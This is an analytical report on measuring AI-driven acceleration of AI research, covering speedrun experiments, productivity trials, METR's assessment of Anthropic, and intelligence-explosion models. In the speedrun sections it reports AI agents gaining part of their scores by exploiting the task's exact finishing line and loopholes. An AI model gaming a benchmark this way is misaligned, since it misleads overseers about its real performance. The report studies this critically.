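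Finally, the model does not separately represent AI with better research judgement than any human. If AI became exceptionally good at choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would treat this as equivalent to doing that one task more cheaply. The original objection therefore still applies within the task, because the model assumes that enough mediocre decisions about research directions equal one excellent decision. Tadepalli finds this assumption more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole. It is reasonable for writing code, where several cheap attempts and a test can often replace one good attempt. It is less convincing for choosing a research direction, because a company may need months of experiments to find out which choice was right.

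## What can experiments show that past trends cannot?

AI companies hire researchers and buy chips at the same time, so records of past progress cannot show how much each contributed. An experiment can separate the two. Suppose a company randomly selects some of its researchers and gives them twice as many chips as the rest. The two groups should on average have equally good people and equally promising projects, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the chips. If the group with more chips gets 32% more done, the elasticity of research output with respect to experimental compute is ln 1.32 / ln 2, or about 0.4.

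The lottery measures what happens when some researchers get more chips and their colleagues do not. If the whole company doubled its chips, researchers might duplicate many of each other's additional experiments, and total output could rise by less than 32%. Measuring that overlap, which is part of what λ describes, would require assigning resources at random to entire laboratories.

### What Ho and Whitfill would test

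Ho and Whitfill, whose two estimates of r for language models differ by a factor of two, proposed several experiments in 2025. One would assign researchers' computing budgets by lottery to measure how much a fixed supply of chips would slow a software-only loop. It would need many participants because some researchers achieve far more than others. If the standard deviation of their output is as large as the average, a company needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 32% difference in average output. With a fourfold difference in budgets, about 30 per group would be enough, but the company would have to withhold more chips from projects it believes in. Colleagues also share ideas and code, which would narrow the difference between the groups' results.

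Another proposal is to test algorithms that work in small training runs in progressively larger ones. This would test Davidson's argument that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments. The early tests need little computing power, but a test at the scale of the largest models needs as much as training one of them, so only a few companies could complete the whole series.

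Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data, and think a large share would make an explosion less likely. Patel and Han ran an experiment on this question by comparing old and new training texts, which they could afford because they used small models.

A trial might vary a researcher's resources by a factor of two or four, so these experiments would not show whether the Jones law holds for the far larger increases in a feedback loop.

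### The cost of a faster training run

Some of the best experimental evidence so far comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

With the hardware and the target fixed, training time is close to a direct measure of A, but it also falls when programmers get more operations per second out of the same chips. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is a gain in training time of this sort. According to two analyses that METR cites, the number of operations needed fell by only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years.

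In July 2026, METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare AI agents working alone with people. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first had to estimate how much human progress costs. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which gave a total speed-up of 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, then raised these estimates by 58% because those for the six records were too low. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

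METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026, gave each 32 chips, and let them spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made the largest real gain, about 1.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with about 1%. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar gain, so each additional dollar bought less. The four models that made progress fell behind people at budgets between $600 and $3,300. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest.

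These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 could easily be too low, since it leaves out the research behind borrowed techniques and most of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. On the other hand, only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes the contest's maintainer would have accepted. Some of the rest came from exploiting the exact finishing line, for example by freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target.

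The study also gives a rare estimate of β. The hours of work needed for a 1% speed-up hardly changed while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β of about zero. If that held for AI research in general, even a small effect of AI labour on progress would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range, and the data are too rough to rule out the Stockfish value of 0.48. With that β, one doubling of efficiency would raise the hours needed for the next 1% by about 40% (if λ is one), which would be hard to detect because the hours are rough estimates that a language model made from code.

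Research on the speedrun also needs unusually little computing power. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two contributors spent about $7,000 on chips for 25 records. If all 25 took as long as the six they described, their labour was worth about $90,000, and computing made up about 7% of the total cost. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing's share at OpenAI is at least 59%. The contest therefore shows what AI labour can do when experiments need little computing power, which is the most favourable case for a software-only loop.

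### Why more spending on agents brought so little

Even if an agent outperforms a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR explain why with a model in which research is like picking apples from a tree and AI can reach only the low branches.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements left, each worth 1%. People can find any of them for $2,500 each, while an agent can find only three, for $500 each. After spending $1,500, the agent has gained 3%, while people with the same budget would have gained 0.6%. But a second run of the agent would find nothing more, and people catch up at $7,500. Halving the agent's cost would not change that $7,500, which depends only on how many improvements the agent can find.

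METR's results fit this description quite well. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, mostly by making small changes to the same few settings, and the maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". The starting record already included a change found by another agent, which in the model leaves fewer easy improvements for the next agent. But noisy measurements or a poor set-up could also have made the gains level off. METR tried starting from a much older record, which would have left more easy improvements to find, but the AI models' training data had contaminated the test.

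In this model, adding copies of the same AI soon stops helping, while a more capable AI can make improvements that the earlier one could not. This is a small-scale version of Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability. The strength of the loop then depends on how much further each generation can get than the one before, which researchers cannot measure by studying only one generation.

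Newer models can evidently do more than the ones in the July study. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest in image recognition, Anthropic's Fable added new ideas to the best existing program. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve that program. They went back to an older one and gained mostly by shortening its training schedule. Fable was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the task, so its scores need careful checking.

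The figures of $600 to $3,300 therefore no longer describe the best agents. Gains may still level off, though, because a more capable agent would also run out of improvements to make to the model, only later. To test this, METR would have to measure how the newer models' gains change with spending.

A speedrun may also suit AI better than most research does, because a program can check every result within minutes. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress on tasks that can be checked this way, and that it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Some ideas found at the speedrun's small scale also work at larger scales. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but settings tuned to one small model probably don't transfer.

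### Trials with programmers

Agents working alone are only part of the loop, since people also work with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the tasks were randomly assigned to be done with AI either allowed or prohibited. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

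This result comes from experts who knew their code very well and used the tools of February to June 2025, so it provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026. The study's more lasting finding is that the programmers, in their self-reports, overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most.

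The tasks that programmers did submit show faint signs of this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had them spend eight hours making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot is the most relevant trial so far for a feedback loop, because it measures how much more one generation of models helps with actual AI research than the previous generation did. But it covers only one task, and that task has an easily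 measured result.

### Why saving time is not the same as gaining output

A 1.8-fold speed-up in the work can improve the result by much less. If each doubling of working time made the program another 5% faster, eight hours with Fable 5 would achieve what takes about 14.5 hours with Opus 4.6, but the final program would be only about 4% faster than the one Opus 4.6 would produce in eight hours.

People also change what they work on when they have AI. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours a week on their usual work and one hour having AI build a data dashboard that would have taken 20 hours without it. The same work would have taken 59 hours without AI, so AI appears to speed it up by almost 50%. But if the dashboard is worth only two hours of the researcher's usual work, the value of the week's work rises by 2.5%.

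METR (2026) looked for this difference in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Even these lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

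Even when each researcher gets more valuable work done, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the researcher gets 1.32 times as much done. With a labour share of one third and a λ of 0.6, this multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.32^0.2, an increase of about 6%.

### Asking the people who allocate resources

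Large trials are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes several small experiments with people and AI working together, including one that compares people who have the latest AI with people who have none. METR also recommends that AI companies survey managers about the value their staff produce, because managers already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money.

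Managers could also help estimate the elasticities. A company could ask them how much faster research would go with twice the staff, with twice the compute for experiments, and with twice as much of both. The following table shows the answers a perfectly informed manager would give for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, if λ is 0.6 and labour's share is one third.

| σ | Twice the staff | Twice the compute | Twice both | Ten times the staff |
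|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% faster | 28% faster | 52% faster | 24% faster |
| 1 | 15% faster | 32% faster | 52% faster | 58% faster |
| 2 | 17% faster | 34% faster | 52% faster | 92% faster |

The answer for doubling both staff and chips gives λ, and comparing the first two columns gives a good idea of labour's share. But these answers are almost useless for finding σ, because few managers could tell a 12% speed-up from a 17% one. The question about ten times the staff separates the cases clearly, but no manager has seen staff grow tenfold while the supply of chips stayed the same.

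These answers would still be opinions, and managers, like everyone else, have watched staff and computing power grow together. A company could check some of the answers by giving a few randomly chosen teams more chips.

The survey would also leave β unknown, because it covers only the pace of research today. With the values in the middle row, an acceleration on fixed chips requires a β below 0.2. The rough estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun is below 0.2, and the one from Stockfish is well above it.

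## Is the feedback loop visible in AI companies' own data?

AI companies know how fast their models improve, how many people and chips they use, and how much work they hand to AI. A few of these figures became public in 2026. They suggest that progress at one company has sped up, and they can be used for a first rough check of whether the loop could sustain itself.

### A calibration with one missing number

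Cunningham and colleagues made that check in September 2026. In product form, their condition is that r times two elasticities must exceed one. The first elasticity is the response of research effort to capability, and the second is the response of capability to efficiency.

The estimate uses an r of one, based on the assumption that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Its measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of training compute, so tripling the compute adds about 7 points. If better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute does, the score also rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of efficiency.

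The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured this response, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from the recent past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that comes to

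ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

The product of the three factors is then 0.56. A loop of that strength adds to progress but does not sustain an acceleration.

The answer depends on how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth a year, but they also list Ho's 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. The table shows the results with that figure and with faster growth in research effort.

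| Efficiency grows each year | Research effort grows each year | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 9% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 9% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% | 9% |

The loop passes the test with tenfold growth and fails below about sevenfold. But the tenfold figure describes recent years, when research effort probably grew faster too. If effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the loop fails even with tenfold growth. Such growth in effort is plausible, since OpenAI increased the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding a hundredfold.

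The fourfold gain in productivity is even less certain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, it means AI helps Anthropic as much as making its technical staff four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The calculation also pairs the gain staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview with a different model's ECI score.

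Even if staff really became four times as productive, research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs chips. With the labour share of 0.55 that Greenblatt has suggested, the estimated gain falls from 9% to about 5% per point, which is too low for every row of the table.

The 9% figure may also be too low, because it is an average over 16 ECI points, whereas the condition concerns the next one. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those accounted for a 17% gain. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

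They also describe a way to calculate the response without surveys. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute imply that one ECI point is equivalent to running about 16% to 35% more copies of a model. The effect on research effort depends on how much of its research budget a company spends on running AI researchers. At the top of the 16% to 35% range, a company would have to spend about half its research budget this way for each point to raise research effort by 15%, and at the bottom even the whole budget would not be enough. No company has published the share it spends on running AI researchers.

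### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues listed data that companies could share publicly. The table shows which parts of the calibration each of the main items would improve.

| Quantity in the calibration | Present evidence | Data a company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | published estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | training compute of models released since 2024 |
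| Growth of research effort | total staff numbers and the world's supply of chips | research spending over time with a suitable price index, divided among staff, data, experiments and inference; staff by role and seniority |
| Response of research effort to capability | surveys and counts of lines of code | the share of technical advances that AI produces; trials comparing one model with the next; results of AI agents on real training problems |
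| Response of capability to efficiency | the relation between ECI and training compute | efficiency gains measured at several scales |

Most of this data is ordinary accounting, which a company could publish without running any experiments. Competition is the obvious obstacle, since rivals can infer from a new model's training compute how efficient its developer has become.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

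METR got around this obstacle by examining the data in private. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

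METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

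METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its models' AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

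That interval covers the uncertainty within one analysis. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which is a better guide to how much the benchmark data can show. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

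The finding is more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration. He also reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

A factor of two also matters in practice for Anthropic, because its safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting it: progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that its research had not yet sped up by a factor of two. In the private version of that report, its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher value plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor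 of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, the data cannot show whether Anthropic's speedup is above or below two.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

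METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It reviewed the growth of training compute and staff and, as Lorica reports, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It also thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025, when progress first sped up. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's reasoning, though they can check whether the figure fits other evidence.

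Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI would have to increase research labour to produce the speed-up. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If each had contributed half of past progress and only efficiency sped up, efficiency would have to grow three times as fast to double the overall pace. Efficiency comes from research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments follows its previous trend, labour has to rise ninefold, the square of three. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up, Cotra estimates that labour would have to rise four- to ninefold.

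Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the number of experiments would not stay on its old path. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company buys more chips or moves some from other work. METR ruled out training compute, which is different from research compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If research compute rises in proportion to the help from AI, AI accounts for 55% of their joint effect. Of METR's 80%, 44% would then be due to AI and 36% to research compute.

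The next table applies both arguments to METR's range, using the equal weights from Cotra's example. It treats the whole speed-up as the result of faster software research.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in efficiency | Labour gain needed if research compute stays on its old path | Labour gain needed if research compute rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
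| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 4.8 |

The central estimate of 1.9 therefore requires AI to multiply research labour by nearly eight, or by less than three if the company also expanded its experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some independent evidence on which multiplier is closer to the truth. It reports that the company's engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

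METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much research output would rise if people produced eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, and it stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. If code substitutes poorly, people must have become at least 23 times as fast at coding to produce that much, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it substitutes well, people have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the eightfold increase in code.

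Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to how valuable the additional code is. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about two after correcting for this and for AI helping less with the most important code, though Kwa's own central guess is 2.5. If research compute stayed on its earlier trend, a gain of 2.8 would speed up software research about 1.8-fold and overall progress about 1.4-fold, too little to explain METR's central estimate.

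This makes Tadepalli's account attractive, because a gain of 2.8 is what the table requires if research compute rose in proportion. But Anthropic's models have improved since the second quarter, and Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that the newest internal models give a twelvefold gain. Tadepalli's split also assumes that Anthropic could obtain more research compute without its cost rising steeply. If chips were scarce, the company would have added fewer, and AI's share would be larger.

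If a company buys more chips because AI has made its research more productive, those chips are a real consequence of AI and part of an economic feedback loop. But a software intelligence explosion has to work without the extra chips, so AI's own contribution has to be separated from that of the chips. If the percentages are counted as shares of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 under METR's 80% and about 1.4 under Tadepalli's 44%.

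### Reports from the companies themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on how much research they delegate to AI. According to OpenAI, the tenth of its researchers who use internal coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that OpenAI considers the agents worth a lot of computing power. But spending measures input, and a sevenfold rise in it may produce a much smaller rise in useful work.

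Anthropic has begun to report some of what Cunningham and colleagues asked for. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. By August, Claude was leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

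That is a remarkable change in six months, but it does not by itself imply a large gain in research. Suppose "leading" meant full automation, and people did the remaining 74% as before. Even unlimited AI labour on 26% of the tasks would then raise research effort only 2.2-fold, under the task model and the elasticity of 0.61 in Tadepalli's earlier paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. An eight- or tenfold gain would require AI to make people much faster at the work they still lead. It probably does make them faster, since they use it for almost everything, but the 26% does not measure that.

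### Two opposite forecasts

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own calibration implies a figure of only 1.8. More pessimistic inputs can explain a gap this large. If staff have become four times as productive but labour's share of research is one third, the formula gives 5.3. If they have become only twice as productive, it gives 10.7. Someone who accepts these inputs and an r of one should agree with Naam. With Ho's tenfold growth in efficiency, the same inputs give 2.5 and 5.1, so the loop would still be too weak to sustain itself.

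This is a strong argument that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but it is weaker as a forecast because it treats the help from AI as fixed when that help is changing quickly. Naam also argued in September that progress showed no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, made that claim out of date, at least for Anthropic. Naam's other points still hold, including that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain it. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and calls for better data.

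In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. He cites METR's assessment and the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, but his main argument is a comparison with mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours.

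Patel accepts that AI is much better at answering well-defined questions than at asking new ones. He argues that this matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company can use a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter even if nobody understands why it works. Many such recipes combine existing ideas. Patel cites an AI researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers already knew its central mechanism was useful.

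The comparison is convincing for ideas that, like finished mathematical proofs, take little computing power to check. But to find out whether a new method improves a large model, a company may have to train one. Persistence, which Patel regards as AI's great advantage, is much harder to sustain when every failed attempt uses thousands of chips. His argument is therefore better evidence that AI will do most of the thinking in AI research than that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The figures he cites from OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limitation, since they measure how much work AI does and not how much progress the work brings.

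### Faster progress with growing inputs

A self-sustaining acceleration has to work with a fixed number of researchers and chips, and at Anthropic neither stayed fixed. The Jones law shows why this matters. Differentiating its logarithm gives the rate at which the pace of progress itself changes:

growth rate of g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

The pace therefore rises whenever research effort grows faster than g_A / r, even if r is well below one.

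Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, so r is 0.8. A company's research effort has quadrupled every year for a long time, and its efficiency has settled into tripling every year. The company then hires faster, buys more chips and starts using AI in its research, and effort starts to grow 16-fold a year. After one year, efficiency grows about 1.7 times as fast as before, and eventually twice as fast. An outside evaluator would see results very similar to METR's. But if the company kept the same number of staff and chips, and AI took over all the research, each doubling of efficiency would take 11% longer than the one before.

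With an r of 1.2, the company could reach the same doubled pace by raising the growth of its research effort from 2.5-fold to 6.4-fold a year, and progress would keep accelerating after the freeze. The final speed-up is the same for both values of r, so to tell them apart an evaluator needs to know how fast research effort grew, which Anthropic has not published.

Kwa illustrates how much of a future acceleration could come from chips. Research compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research input 1.6-fold a year without help from AI. If research compute rose eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research input would be 5.1 times as large, with chips contributing a factor of 2.5 and AI a factor of 2.

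Research gets harder as the easier improvements are used up, and Cotra points out that a company working at twice the pace uses them up twice as fast. If hiring and chip purchases continue at their old rates, the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. For this reason, Cotra thinks the gain in research labour may already be about tenfold. If the help grows faster than this requires, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

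The pace of AI progress has almost doubled before, at a time when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up against a period that began just before that change, so the recent doubling comes on top of it. But the earlier acceleration looks like a single step. METR assumes one constant rate of progress for the following year and a half and another since October 2025. Comparing these two rates cannot show whether the pace was still rising within the second period, as it would if the feedback loop had begun to sustain itself.

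## Would a value fitted to the past hold once AI does the research?

An equation can fit the past closely and still fail soon afterwards. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a famous example in the journal *Science* in 1960. They took 24 estimates of the world's population at dates from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

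N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator shrinks to zero late in 2026, so the formula gives an infinite population. They gave the date as Friday 13 November.

The reasoning behind the curve resembles the AI feedback loop. In most species, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people, who can communicate and cooperate, do better the more of them there are, so the growth rate rises with the population:

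g_N = θ · N^1.01

This is the equation for a loop in which AI does all the research on fixed chips, g_A = θ · A^(λ−β), with N in place of A and λ − β equal to 1.01.

The curve typically differed from the population estimates by only 7%, and the standard error of the predicted date was 5.5 years. The group calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the data of his time. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

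The curve failed because people began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since dropped to about 1%, whereas the curve required 3.7% by 2000. The change was hard to see in the population itself. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, 26 years after the growth rate peaked, there were still more people than the curve predicted. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the data diverged from the curve around 2000, and a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well. Even the predicted date was therefore less certain than its standard error suggested.

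Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a break in the feedback loop between population and technology. For most of history, more people made more discoveries, and better technology supported more people. After the 1960s, technology kept improving but no longer made the population grow faster. The equation combined both effects in one exponent, so nobody could have learned from the fit that one of them was about to change.

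That link looks more secure in AI. Parents may choose to have fewer children as they get richer, but a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of it on the same chips, and has good reason to do so. Alexander suggests that AI might revive the old loop, because it can turn money into researchers.

In another respect, a forecast for AI is a bolder extrapolation than the one for population. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their law to a loop that had been running for two thousand years. The estimates of r come from a period when people did nearly all the research, but forecasters apply them to a period when people do none. An accelerating curve also soon extends beyond the data it was fitted to. The population estimates covered almost five doublings, and the fitted curve predicted the next five within 67 years.

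### Would λ and β stay the same?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what would happen if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's values for past research, between 1.2 and 1.9. It assumes that AI does all the research and meets no other bottleneck. Under these assumptions, progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

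Full automation would raise research effort far beyond the range of the data used to estimate the duplication parameter λ. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so the increase would be about a thousandfold. By comparison, research effort on computer chips, one of the best records available, rose 18-fold in 43 years. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.3 at that scale, with β at 0.5, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and progress would slow.

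Copies of one model may well duplicate each other's work more than people do, as GPT-5.5's repetitive attempts in METR's speedrun study suggest. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds that only a fraction of what AI researchers produce may pass the checks required before an idea is used in the next model. If people have to review every change, that fraction could shrink as the amount of work grows.

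AI researchers can think faster than people, and a researcher who thinks thirty times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work, as extra researchers can. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden, therefore treats faster researchers separately from additional ones. With λ at 0.6 and labour's share of research at one half, thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think thirty times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. A λ estimated from staff numbers doesn't capture this difference, because human researchers have never suddenly become thirty times as fast.

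The difficulty parameter β could also rise or fall. Improvements become harder to find at a faster rate in most fields than in software, and Davidson and Houlden suggest that software may become more like those fields as it matures. A new kind of AI might instead make many new, easy improvements possible.

### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Their r already allows for labour's share of research, so the threshold is one. They drew four inputs at random from these ranges:

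| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | a measured value for computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | small surveys and a simple formula |
| Distance to the ceiling, in powers of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 | guesses about how much better than a brain AI could learn |
| λ multiplied by labour's share | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | assumed values of 0.6 and one half |

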